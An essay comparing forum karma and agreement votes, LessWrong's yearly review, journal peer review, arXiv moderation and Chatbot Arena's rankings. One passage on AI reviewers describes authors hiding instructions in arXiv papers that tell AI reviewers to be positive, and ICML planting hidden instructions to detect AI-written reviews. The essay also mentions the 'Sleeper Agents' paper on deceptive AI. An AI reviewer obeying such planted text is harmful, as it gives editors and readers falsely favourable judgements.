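In June 2022 LessWrong added agreement votes to all new comments. In *"Two-factor" voting ("two dimensional": karma, agreement) for EA forum?*, david_reinstein (2022) suggested that the EA Forum do the same, so that users could show whether they agreed with a claim separately from whether they valued the contribution. The forum later added them. Agreement votes can be normal or strong, but they don't change the author's karma or the order of the comments.

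Suppose a thread is full of praise for a charity, and someone comments with a careful calculation suggesting that the charity's results are half as good as it reports. Twelve readers find the comment worth reading, but ten of them think it is wrong.

| Readers | Points per vote | Karma | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 newcomers | 1 | +5 | 5 disagree: −5 |
| 6 regulars | 2 | +12 | 2 agree, 4 disagree: −4 |
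| 1 veteran, voting strongly | 9 | +9 | disagrees: −9 |
| Total | | +26 | −18 |

With 26 karma, the comment appears near the top of the thread, while its agreement score of −18 shows that most voters reject the conclusion. If the same people had had only one vote and used it to express agreement, the comment would have scored −18 and ranked at the bottom. A one-line comment repeating what everyone already thinks might get 3 karma and an agreement score of +30, and would rank below the calculation.

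The agreement total doesn't show how many people voted. Half of the −18 comes from one veteran user, but ten mild objections could produce the same number. GreaterWrong, an alternative website for reading both forums, instead shows the ratio of people who agree to people who disagree, which here would be 2:10.

LessWrong users raised several objections to the second vote. Some found it tiring to make two judgements about every comment. Others had wanted a vote on whether a comment was true, and doubted that people would understand "agree" that way. A comment that makes five claims gets only one agreement score. One user argued that agreement should affect the ranking, since people have more reason to recommend a comment they believe is right. That objection is strongest in threads that ask a factual question, where readers mainly want the correct answer. A member of the site's team expected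 voters in such threads to give the right answer high karma anyway.

These are users' impressions from the first days of the system. They don't show how often the two scores differ, or whether people now give more karma to comments they disagree with. The description of the karma vote may also affect how people use it. In 2025 the EA Forum changed that description from "How much do you like this overall?" to "Is this a valuable contribution?", according to *EA Forum update (June 2025)* (2025).

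### Voting again a year later

Karma mostly records what readers thought in a post's first days. Since the end of 2019, LessWrong has also held a yearly review, in which users judge posts that are about a year old or older. The team started it to counter the internet's focus on whatever is currently popular. *Are we full of bullshit?* (2025), which opened the review of posts from 2024, argues that a field without decisive experiments needs a way to check whether the ideas that once excited people still make sense.

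LessWrong describes its review as having three stages. For two weeks, users nominate posts by casting preliminary votes, and posts with at least two positive votes advance. Users then spend a month writing reviews, ideally with evidence such as how a post changed someone's plans or what misunderstanding it caused. Posts with at least one review enter a two-week final vote.

Each voter has 500 points to spend. A vote of strength 1 costs 1 point, a vote of strength 4 costs 10 and a vote of strength 9 costs 45. These prices fit the formula:

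cost = s(s + 1)/2

where s is the strength of the vote. Each extra unit of strength costs one point more than the last, so a voter can afford fifty votes of strength 4 but only eleven of strength 9. This encourages people to save their strongest votes for the few posts they care most about.

The software then multiplies each vote by the voter's strong-vote power. According to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, this replaced a rule that counted votes from users with at least 1,000 karma three times as much as other users' votes. A vote of 9 now counts as 81 if the voter has 10,000 karma and as 9 if the voter has none.

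Voters can also exploit the rule that stronger votes use more points. In *Bounty offered for Analysis of the Results*, a discussion of the first review, voters noticed that they could save points by lowering all their votes equally. With 50 finalists, giving ten posts a 9 uses 450 points. Giving those ten an 8 and the other forty a −1 keeps the same gaps between posts but uses only 400. Someone who knows this has more influence than someone who votes sincerely and leaves most posts at zero.

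### How popular posts fared

LessWrong users wrote 4,826 posts in 2024 and nominated 671 of them. According to *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, 196 posts received at least one review and a positive vote total, and the top 50 earned a place in the "Best of LessWrong" collection. Comparing LessWrong's list of the year's highest-karma posts with the summaries on its LessWrong "Best of" page gives at least this much overlap:

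| Position by karma | Posts | Also among the review's top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 | 3 |
| 11–20 | 10 | 5 |
| 21–50 | 30 | 11 |

The top 50 posts by karma included 19 winners, whereas 50 posts picked at random would include about half of one on average, so karma is a useful first filter. But within the top 50, higher-ranked posts were no more likely to be winners. Three of the first ten were winners, compared with 16 of the next forty. About 30 winners came from outside the top 50. The karma totals date from after the review, so the attention it brought to the winners may have increased the overlap.

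Some of the difference arises because the two votes reward different things. The three posts with the most karma were the site's own fundraising appeal, an album of songs released on April Fools' Day and an archive of OpenAI emails. People may have had good reasons to upvote all three, but the review is meant to honour intellectual contributions. Posts can also miss the final vote by accident, because the rules require someone to review them first. *Sleeper Agents*, a well-known paper on deceptive AI models, had 310 karma, but nobody had reviewed it.

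Earlier comparisons found a moderate correlation between karma and review votes. In the first review, which covered posts from 2018, the correlation was 0.355, so karma accounted for about 13% of the variation in the votes. Leaving out one post raised the correlation to 0.425. The calculation covered only finalists, which had already passed a nomination stage, so the relationship may be stronger across all posts.

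*What is the relationship between impact and EA Forum karma* cites a correlation of 0.47 between karma, adjusted for the forum's growth, and the ranking in a similar review of a decade of effective altruist writing. It also finds a correlation of 0.4 between karma and estimates of the good that posts had done, but it had estimates for only eight posts, and a correlation that large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.3).

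The review is not an independent check on karma. Only 363 people voted on the posts from 2024, and 94 wrote reviews. These people belong to the same community that gave the posts their karma, and votes from those with the most karma count the most. Voters are also more likely to have read the popular posts. Waiting a year lets excitement fade and gives people time to find out whether they used an idea, but it doesn't remove beliefs that the whole community shares.

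Voters may also judge the author. The post that lowered the correlation in the first review scored −140, apparently because voters did not want its author in the planned book. A member of the team thought the post's main idea was basically true and worried that the vote had felt more like ranking posts by prestige than by truth or usefulness.

Any review of a post, even a hostile one, can help it qualify for the final vote, which gives critics a reason not to write one. One user proposed that critical reviews shouldn't count towards qualifying. Another wanted an "anti-review" to find popular posts that had turned out to be false. The team replied that such posts can already be found by comparing karma with the review's results, although a post can also do badly because nobody nominated it. *Deeper Reviews for the top 15 of the 2024 Review* acknowledges that even the leading posts needed more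 thorough evaluation. LessWrong shows well-received reviews beside the winning posts, so later readers can see serious objections.

### Posts on which everyone has an opinion

The most common complaint about karma on the EA Forum is that it favours subjects everyone can judge. Readers specialise in different subjects, such as animal welfare or global health, but nearly all of them have views on the effective altruism community. Suppose 1,000 people read the forum, 100 of them understand biosecurity, and each vote is a normal one-point vote. If 60% of those 100 upvote an excellent biosecurity post, it gets 60 karma. If only 15% of all readers upvote a post about a quarrel within the community, it gets 150.

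Some users replied that this happens in all mass communication, and asked who had the right to decide that the other posts mattered more. *Forum karma overrates some posts* includes a proposal to rank posts separately within each subject and then combine the rankings, as if each group of specialists had a vote. The EA Forum chose a simpler remedy, moving community posts out of the main list and into their own section.

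In 2026 the EA Forum began testing a "Featured" homepage. Moderators choose posts that are engaging, clear and honest, and that could change how someone trying to do the most good uses their resources. When the test began, one person chose the posts. To offset the moderators' blind spots, the page also includes nearly all posts with more than 100 karma. Community posts, announcements and organisations' updates still need a moderator's approval. The forum's team expected moderators to choose about six posts a week and the karma rule to add two.

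Users pointed out that a post is less likely to reach 100 karma if the default page doesn't show it. Good motivational writing may also lose readers, and the person who runs the page accepts that this would be a loss. Many criticisms of the Centre for Effective Altruism will probably count as community posts and stay off the page. Criticism that could redirect money or people would still qualify, but the Centre's own staff decide which posts meet that test.

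### Do weighted votes entrench insiders?

*Revisiting the karma system* argues that weighted votes encourage groupthink by letting a fairly small group decide what everyone sees. Its author had a strong vote worth 5 points after writing fewer than a dozen top-level posts. The essay also criticises karma inflation, in which heavier votes raise the scores of recent posts compared with older ones. Sorting the archive by karma therefore tends to put newer posts first, even if older ones were as good.

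The effect is probably strongest on comments, which get fewer votes than posts. In *Vote power should scale with karma*, an EA Forum poll discussion, a user whose strong vote counts for 8 points says the gap in voting power between experienced and new users is too wide. The same user has seen a couple of heavy downvotes bury reasonable comments in threads about animal welfare. Another participant says weighted votes keep moderation manageable, and usually agrees when a post's score falls below zero.

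A commenter on *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum* was alarmed that insiders could have 16 times the voting power of outsiders. The scale does go up to 16, but according to another comment there, nobody on the EA Forum had reached 25,000 karma, so the heaviest vote was worth 9. Newcomers also gain voting power quickly at first, with a strong vote worth 3 points at 100 karma.

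Both sides rely on anecdotes about past threads and the opinions of people who chose to join a debate about voting rules. Newcomers who left after a few heavy downvotes probably didn't take part. The forums could learn more by recalculating past rankings with every vote counted equally, although that would not show how people would have voted under that rule. Karma also depends on how much someone has written that the forum's users liked, so an outside expert with little time to post starts with the same one-point vote as any other new user.

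### Rules on AI-written posts

Karma can push a bad post down only after some people have spent time on it. AI has made this a bigger burden, because it can write a long, plausible post in seconds. In *Wholly AI generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum*, a daily reader complains that new users' posts, many of them apparently written entirely by AI, make it harder to find worthwhile work by newcomers. One commenter replies that karma is enough, since a post that is hard to assess will get few votes and little visibility. Karma protects people who read only the front page, but not those who look through new posts and cast the first votes.

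LessWrong tightened its rules on AI-written text in March 2026. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* requires authors to put such text in blocks labelled with the name of the model. The rule also covers human writing that an AI has substantially revised and AI writing that a person has edited. It exempts light editing, computer code and research done with AI, provided a person writes the words. Detection software automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold, including those by established users. The earlier *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* barred first-time writers from using any AI text. New users may now use the labelled blocks, but moderators are unlikely to approve a post that consists mostly of them.

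LessWrong's main reason for labelling AI text is that readers treat a post as the author's testimony. If someone asks why the author is so confident of a claim, the author should be able to answer, but an AI's rewording may have added confidence the author never had. Neel Nanda, an AI researcher who dictates drafts and has an AI tidy them, objected that several of his popular posts would need the label. The moderators answered that they accept dictation followed by light editing, and that his posts had scored zero on their AI-text detector. They were less willing to let authors vouch for their own text, because even experienced users had misjudged how much an AI had changed their writing.

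The EA Forum leaves more of the choice to readers. *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (Tremlett and Francis, 2026) at first required authors to disclose AI writing. Some disclosed help that didn't need mentioning, while others claimed to have substantially edited posts that were mostly AI-generated. Since July 3, 2026, the site has scanned every post with the AI detector Pangram and labelled those above certain scores as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. The moderators set the thresholds so that some posts with a little AI text get no label, and authors can dispute the result.

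Moderators still check each new user's first post or comment. They can keep a weak post off the front page by moving it to the author's personal blog, and *EA Forum LLM-use policy* says they will probably do this with text written entirely by AI. Comments don't get automatic labels, so readers casting agreement votes may not know whether the person who posted a comment wrote it.

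## Journals and arXiv: novelty, significance and soundness

Most scientific journals judge papers before publishing them, unlike LessWrong and the EA Forum, where users vote on posts that are already public. An editor reads each submitted paper, rejects many without further review and sends the rest to two or three researchers in the same field for peer review. The editor then accepts each reviewed paper, rejects it or asks for changes. Journals usually publish their criteria, so outsiders can compare the stated objective with the results.

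### Novelty and importance

*Lifting the curtain on editorial decisions* (Skipper, 2021), by *Nature*'s editor in chief, sets out the journal's criteria. The evidence must support the conclusions, and the work must also have "outstanding scientific importance" and interest readers in many fields. Staff editors consider novelty before they send a paper to reviewers. *Science* asks for "novel and broadly important" work, according to its description on SciRev, a website where researchers review journals.

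A study that repeats an earlier one can't easily meet such criteria. *Are Psychology Journals Anti-replication?* cites an analysis of 100 leading journals that found only 1% of published studies were replications, and a survey in which 54% of social science reviewers preferred new findings. Results that show no effect are also scarce. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, examined 3,066 results from 200 papers and estimated that 89.6% were statistically significant, meaning that such results would be rare if there were no real effect.

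A journal that selects for surprising positive results will publish a larger share of false ones, even when every researcher is equally careful. Suppose researchers test 1,000 claims that their field expects to hold, of which 500 are true, and 1,000 surprising claims, of which 100 are true. Their tests confirm 80% of true claims and wrongly confirm 5% of false ones. The expected claims produce 400 correct positive results and 25 false ones, so about 6% of the positive results are wrong. The surprising claims produce 80 correct and 45 false ones, so 36% are wrong, about six times the share for expected claims.

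### Citations and failed replications

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, looked for such a conflict in the citation counts of 80 papers that three large projects had tried to replicate. The papers came from psychology journals, economics journals, *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, those that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that succeeded, or about 16 more a year. For comparison, a typical paper in the psychology journals received three to six citations a year. The gap persisted after the failures became public, and only 12% of later citations to the nonreplicable papers mentioned the failure.

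Other researchers had bet on the outcomes before the replications took place, and their bets predicted the results well. The papers they doubted tended to have more citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers also notice weak papers but apply lower standards when a result is interesting, though they acknowledge that they couldn't test this. A commenter on *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog that borrows the study's title, offered a simpler explanation. Surprising results are more often flukes and also attract more attention, so the pattern could appear even if reviewers treated every paper alike.

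The post objects to the study's press release, which reported 153 more citations as "153 times more". It also objects to classifying papers as replicable or nonreplicable based on whether a single new study reached statistical significance. When Serra-Garcia and Gneezy instead compared the size of the new effect with the original one, the link with citations was weaker (p = 0.057).

Other studies disagree about the link between citations and replicability. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* reports that citations do not predict replicability in psychology. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, describe two earlier analyses in which papers that replicated had slightly more citations, although the difference could have been due to chance. Clark and colleagues also followed 228 psychology papers before and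 after a failed replication. They estimated that the failure reduced citations by 14% on average, from about 24 a year to 21, and that the reduction grew with time. This contradicts the finding that researchers take no notice of failures. But because the study compared each paper only with its own earlier record, it can't show whether papers that failed to replicate had more citations to begin with.

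A failed replication doesn't prove the original finding false. Tyner and colleagues retested claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018, and 49.3% replicated by the usual test of statistical significance. Across 13 definitions of success, the figure ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, reanalysed the same data and found that one original study and one replication often provide too little information for a firm conclusion. Some of the 80 papers in the citation study are therefore probably in the wrong group. The evidence for a negative link between citations and truth is mixed, but none of these studies supports treating a high citation count as a sign that a finding will hold up.

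### False news and novelty on Twitter

Novelty may also help false claims spread outside science. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, followed about 126,000 chains of retweets on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, all of stories that six fact-checking organisations had assessed. False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, and true stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. Removing automated accounts from the data did not change the main result.

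To measure novelty, the researchers sampled users and compared the topics of each story with those of the tweets the user could have seen in the previous 60 days. False stories differed from those tweets more than true stories did, and drew replies that expressed more surprise and disgust. By this measure, an old hoax is novel to anyone who hasn't come across it lately. The study did not establish that people shared the stories because they were novel.

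*Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (Juul and Ugander, 2021) challenged part of the result. Large retweet chains differ from small ones in shape and speed, whatever they are about. When Juul and Ugander compared true and false chains of the same size, the differences almost disappeared. False stories apparently spread like true ones, except that each person who sees one is somewhat more likely to share it.

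The choice of stories is a bigger limitation. Fact-checkers investigate claims that somebody doubts, so routine true news, such as election results, rarely appears in the data. Vosoughi and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second set of stories that fact-checkers had not selected, but these were still rumours. The 70% figure applies to contested stories and can't be extended to all news.

### PLOS ONE and soundness alone

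PLOS ONE, which the non-profit publisher PLOS launched in 2006, does not consider novelty or importance when deciding whether to publish a paper. Its *Journal Information* lists seven criteria. The work must be original research that has not appeared elsewhere, meet a high technical standard, support its conclusions with data, be clearly written, and follow the rules on ethics and reporting. The journal assesses validity and "not perceived significance", and accepts replications and studies with null results. A guide for its editors includes the instruction "DO NOT consider novelty". In 2017, PLOS ONE still described importance as something for readers to judge after publication.

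PLOS ONE published 31,509 papers in 2013, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *PLOS ONE shrinks by 11 percent* (2016). By 2017 its output had fallen by 35%, and *Scientific Reports*, which also selects for soundness, had overtaken it as the world's largest journal. The Scholarly Kitchen (2018) notes that PLOS ONE's impact factor, roughly the average number of citations to a journal's recent papers, had dropped every year, to 2.806. Authors consider impact factor when they choose a journal because employers and funders do. A journal that accepts sound papers of little general interest tends to have a low impact factor, so PLOS ONE's own criteria make it less attractive to authors.

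PLOS ONE's acceptance rate has also fallen, from 48% of papers submitted in the first half of 2020 to 31% of those submitted in the first half of 2023. PLOS's *Publication metrics* puts the rate at 26% for 2025, when the journal published 18,300 articles. The journal's public statements still rule out judging importance, so a soundness test can reject about three in four papers. Either weaker papers are arriving or editors are applying the same criteria more strictly, and the acceptance rates alone can't show which.

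### eLife's two scales

In 2023, the biology and medicine journal eLife stopped accepting or rejecting papers after peer review. It now publishes every paper it sends to reviewers, with their reports and a short assessment that grades the significance of the findings and the strength of the evidence separately. For example, eLife defines "important" findings as having implications beyond one subfield and "valuable" findings as mattering within a subfield. "Solid" evidence has only minor weaknesses, while "incomplete" evidence only partly supports the main claims.

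The separation resembles the one between karma and agreement on LessWrong, except that experts give both grades. It lets an editor describe a finding as both exciting and poorly supported. One of eLife's invented examples is a "fundamental" discovery about how cells move, with some "inadequate" analyses. A conventional journal would have to accept or reject such a paper, and if it accepted the paper, readers might never learn about the doubts.

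Readers don't always understand the grades as eLife intended. Hardwicke, Schiavone and colleagues (2024), in *An empirical appraisal of eLife’s assessment vocabulary*, asked 301 people, nearly all with doctorates, to score imaginary studies from 0 to 100 based on these words. The table gives the median scores, with eLife's highest grade at the top.

| Significance | Score | Strength of evidence | Score |
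|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark | 94 | Exceptional | 95 |
| Fundamental | 83 | Compelling | 80 |
| Important | 72 | Convincing | 75 |
| Valuable | 70 | Solid | 74 |
| Useful | 60 | Incomplete | 20 |
| | | Inadequate | 10 |

Only 20% of participants put the significance terms in the intended order, and only 15% the evidence terms. With plain labels, such as "high importance" and "weak support", the shares rose to 62% and 67%. Even "useful", the lowest significance grade, scored 60, so a reader could easily think a paper is better than its reviewers did. Hardwicke and colleagues suggest printing the full scale beside each assessment, which would probably help.

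eLife also still turns most papers away. *How and why eLife selects papers for peer review* explains that editors consider whether they can find good reviewers and whether the reviews would be valuable to other scientists. In 2025 about 65% of submissions did not get that far. Readers see the grades of the papers that passed, but they can't see how editors judged the rest.

eLife lost its impact factor because it publishes papers whose evidence it has graded as weak. In November 2024 Clarivate, which calculates impact factors, decided that its Web of Science index would list only eLife papers with evidence graded "solid" or better, which in effect turned eLife's scale back into a decision to accept or reject. Partly indexed journals don't receive an impact factor. eLife objected that papers with lower grades could still appear in fully indexed journals, and that one already had. When that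 happens, the index includes the same work without a warning.

Rodgers and Pattinson, who work for eLife, report that submissions to the journal fell from 6,396 in 2024 to 2,853 in 2025. The drop was 80% in China and 75% in Italy, but only 23% in France and 18% in the United Kingdom, which suggests that many authors left because their employers or funders count impact factors. More than 100 institutions and funders, over 95% of those that replied, told eLife that they still consider its papers, but those that had stopped may have been less likely to reply.

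Editors sent 35% of submissions to review in 2025, up from 27%, and Rodgers and Pattinson conclude that the journal mainly lost weaker papers. But the share could also have risen because editors with fewer papers to choose from lowered their standards. eLife's *Scientific Publishing* adds that the distribution of grades hardly changed. This is weak evidence that quality held steady, because eLife's own editors and reviewers give the grades and may judge each paper against the others they see.

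### How often reviewers agree

All these systems depend on different reviewers judging the same paper similarly. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that asks reviewers about originality and significance as well as soundness, has tested this twice. In 2014 the organisers sent 166 papers to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 43 of them, or 26%. In 2021, when the conference was more than five times as large, they repeated the test with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23%.

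Those percentages make review look more consistent than it is, because both committees reject most papers and so agree easily on the weak ones. Suppose each committee accepts 230 papers out of 1,000 and they disagree on 230. Then 115 of the papers each committee accepts, or half, were rejected by the other. If the committees chose at random, they would disagree on about 354 papers and both accept only about 53. Review at NeurIPS is therefore much more consistent than chance, but repeating it would replace about half of the accepted papers.

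Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, checked the papers' citations seven years later in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores did not correlate with later citations. Among rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at spotting poor papers and bad at identifying the best ones. Citations are a doubtful measure of quality, as the replication studies show, but the result fits the idea that reviewers find serious flaws more reliably than they predict importance. The experiments can't confirm that idea, because the committees made one overall decision on each paper, with no separate vote on soundness.

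### What arXiv's moderators check

arXiv, a free website for research papers that the physicist Paul Ginsparg started in 1991, does without peer review. Volunteer moderators check that a submission is on topic, is in the right category and looks like a serious piece of research. They can decline course projects, research proposals and papers that no reviewer could sensibly assess, but they don't check whether the results are correct. In 2002 and 2003 Grigori Perelman posted a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, on arXiv and never sent it to a journal. In July 2023 a Korean team posted papers on LK-99, a material they described as superconducting at room temperature, and within weeks other laboratories had found that it was not. Both sets of papers belonged on the site by its own criteria.

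arXiv lists each day's papers by submission time and has no votes, yet order still matters. Haque and Ginsparg (2009), in *Positional effects on citation and readership in arXiv*, found that papers near the top of the daily list later received more citations. Most of the effect came from authors who hurried to submit papers they wanted people to notice. But papers that reached the top by accident also did better, much as a higher position brings more comments on Reddit.

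On October 31, 2025, arXiv restricted computer science surveys, which review other people's research, and position papers, which argue for a view. Submitters must now show that a journal or conference has accepted the paper after peer review. Workshop reviews generally don't count. arXiv had always accepted such papers only at its moderators' discretion, but language models had made them easy to produce, and hundreds of surveys were arriving every month. Moderators found that most were little more than annotated lists of references.

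The rule saves volunteers a lot of reading, but it delays good surveys by months in a field where surveys go out of date quickly. It also makes access depend on conference and journal decisions, and the NeurIPS experiments suggest that different reviewers would have reversed many of these decisions. The rule doesn't apply to new experimental papers, including bad ones.

### AI-written papers and AI reviewers

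Fluent writing used to be some evidence of the work behind a paper. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) estimated that authors who began using AI to write posted about a third more papers on arXiv. More complex prose was associated with a better chance of later publication for papers written without AI, but a worse chance for AI-assisted papers. Moderators who can't check results have therefore lost one of their quick ways to judge a paper.

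arXiv has responded by looking more closely at who submits. Since January 2026, an academic email address has no longer been enough for a first-time author, who also needs earlier papers on the site or a personal endorsement from an established one. In May, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain clear proof that nobody checked the AI's output, such as invented references. Banned authors must afterwards have papers accepted by a peer-reviewed venue before posting them. An invented reference is easy to verify, but a careful author can remove it and leave a false result in place.

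Reviewers use AI as well. Pangram, the company whose detector the EA Forum uses, analysed about 76,000 reviews written for the 2026 edition of ICLR, another large AI conference, and classed 21% as entirely AI-generated. Some authors had already tried to exploit AI reviewing. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 arXiv papers containing hidden instructions for AI reviewers to be positive. This is an example of the adversarial form of Goodhart's law.

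The organisers of ICML, a third such conference, used the same trick to catch reviewers in 2026. They hid instructions in the submitted papers that made a chatbot include particular phrases in its review. In March they rejected 497 papers, regardless of quality, because they were submitted by reviewers who had used AI after agreeing not to. Reviewers who had agreed to a more permissive policy could use AI for help.

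AI reviewers might still be worth having if they judge research well. The project behind the replications by Tyner and colleagues tested how well people and software could predict which findings would replicate. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that two groups of people were right 76% and 78% of the time by their best measures, while none of three automated methods was consistently effective. The project began in 2019, so this result is weak evidence about the much stronger models that reviewers use now.

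If a future experiment gave the same papers to two committees that both relied on AI, the committees might well agree more often than the NeurIPS committees did. But reviewers who all used the same model would share its mistakes, so their agreement would be little more informative than a single review.

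## Chatbot Arena: votes on AI answers

Anyone who visits a website and asks a question can vote in the best-known public ranking of AI models, whereas journals rely on the judgement of a few experts. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became a company called LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. By June 2026 Arena had more than 10 million monthly users, over 82 million votes and annualised revenue of $100 million. Since September 2025 it has sold evaluations to businesses, including the laboratories whose models it ranks.

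A visitor types a question, gets answers from two anonymous models, and picks the better answer or declares a tie. Voters can't see each other's votes, so they can't copy them as people do on Reddit. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, software discards votes from conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its identity, and votes from people who seem to choose arbitrarily.

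### The Bradley–Terry model

A plain win rate would favour a model that had mostly met weak opponents. Arena instead uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each AI model a rating R and assumes that:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The software chooses the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Only the difference between two ratings matters:

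| Lead in points | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

The formula can compare models that have never been paired in a vote. If A wins 64% of votes against B, and B wins 64% against C, then A is 200 points above C and should win 76% of votes against it. This assumes that strength is a single quantity. If A wins mainly on coding questions and C is unusually good at poems, the prediction may be wrong for both kinds of question.

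A small lead may be due to chance. Two models 10 points apart would need about 4,600 votes comparing them directly before the usual 95% margin of error ruled out a tie. Since November 2025, Arena has therefore shown each model's position in the table alongside the best and worst ranks that its margin of error allows.

### Length, formatting and style control

In 2024 many users wondered why the small model GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, found that the length and formatting of the models' answers explained much of this. Voters favoured long answers and, to a lesser extent, ones with lists, headings and bold type.

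The group's remedy, style control, adds these features to the regression that produces the ratings:

log-odds that A wins = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each β is a model's strength, and each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length. Each γ measures how strongly the corresponding feature sways voters. To calculate z for length, the software divides the difference in length by the sum of the two lengths, then rescales the result. Before rescaling, the result is 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens.

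Length had a coefficient of 0.249, and none of the three formatting features exceeded 0.031. If one unit of z is a standard deviation, an answer that much longer than an equally good rival wins about 56% of votes, equivalent to a lead of about 43 rating points. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, so much of the apparent preference for lists was due to a preference for longer answers.

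Style control changed the ranking considerably (ties allow several models to share a rank):

| Model | All questions, votes alone | All questions, style control | Hard questions, votes alone | Hard questions, style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |

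Style control can overcorrect when an answer is long because it works through a problem step by step, since it then attributes some of the answer's quality to style. LMSYS acknowledged this and hoped to run randomised trials. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended the method to the emotional tone of answers and noted the same weakness.

Arena has since used the technique against other biases. It found that when a battle started in the middle of an ordinary chat, voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company that had supplied the earlier replies. It began correcting for both biases in May 2026.

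### Votes and checked facts

Style control does not correct for votes won by short, plain answers that are false. Surge AI, a company with a commercial interest in rival ways of rating AI, examined 500 of the site's votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning answer had invented a line of dialogue from *The Wizard of Oz*. The 52% figure is hard to believe if taken literally. Two people choosing at random between two answers would disagree half the time, so the figure would make the votes worthless, yet newer models have generally beaten older ones in the ranking.

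In July 2026, Arena published a much larger comparison, based on a sample of about 170,000 battles. Software extracted more than 2 million factual claims from the answers, and AI agents searched the web to estimate how likely each claim was to be true. Arena adjusted the estimates using a set of claims that had already been verified. In ordinary chats, 87% of claims were true and answers averaged five claims each. If errors were independent, about half of all five-claim answers would contain at least one error. Errors probably cluster in bad answers, which would make the share smaller.

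Models that did well in votes were only slightly more accurate than the rest, and Arena calls the vote and accuracy scores "largely orthogonal". Most top models lost points once accuracy counted. OpenAI's models and Grok tended to rise or hold steady, Claude and Google's Gemini tended to fall or hold steady, and models from Meta and Baidu fell heavily. Nearly every company's models had become more popular with voters over time, but only OpenAI's had also steadily become more accurate.

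These comparisons use models' overall scores, so they don't show how often people voted for the less accurate answer. The checking also relies on AI, which may make the same mistakes as the models it checks.

Visitors can now choose a ranking, off by default, that gives accuracy a weight of 25% and votes 75%. For each pair of answers, the software compares the average probability that their claims are true. An answer with nine true claims out of ten therefore loses on accuracy to one with two out of two, although it contains seven more true claims. An answer with no checkable claims ties with a truthful one and beats a false one, so a model that avoided saying anything definite would never lose on accuracy, only on votes. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) concedes that the checks are "very pedantic" and gives this as a reason for not ranking by accuracy alone.

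Arena's Expert ranking, introduced in November 2025, counts only votes on the 5.5% of questions that look most demanding and specific. People who can ask such questions are probably better judges of the answers, but the ranking selects questions rather than voters with proven expertise.

### Llama 4 and "The Leaderboard Illusion"

A high place in the table brings publicity, so companies have reason to aim for it. In April 2025 Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick model rose to second place, and users were puzzled to find it worse than models below it. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* relays a likely explanation from TechCrunch, that Meta had entered a different version from the one it released, "optimized for conversationality". Surge AI gives the example of a user who asked Maverick for the time and got bullet points, bold type and emojis but no answer.

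The site replied that it had helped Meta with pre-release testing, as it had many other companies. It also changed its policies. Under the current rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a company that wants a model's score listed before release must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if it turns out to be different.

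Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) made a broader complaint in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They analysed 2 million battles and found that a few companies had privately tested many unreleased versions and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta had tested 27 versions in the run-up to Llama 4, and Google 10 in the first three months of 2025. The paper found no private tests by academic laboratories. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

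How much this practice helps depends on why the versions' scores differ. If a company tests ten identical copies of a model with 3,000 votes each, chance gives each rating a typical error of about 6 points, so the highest-rated copy will score about 10 points too high. New votes after release will remove that advantage. If the ten versions instead differ in their appeal to voters, with a standard deviation of 30 points, choosing the best gains about 45 points, and almost all of that gain lasts.

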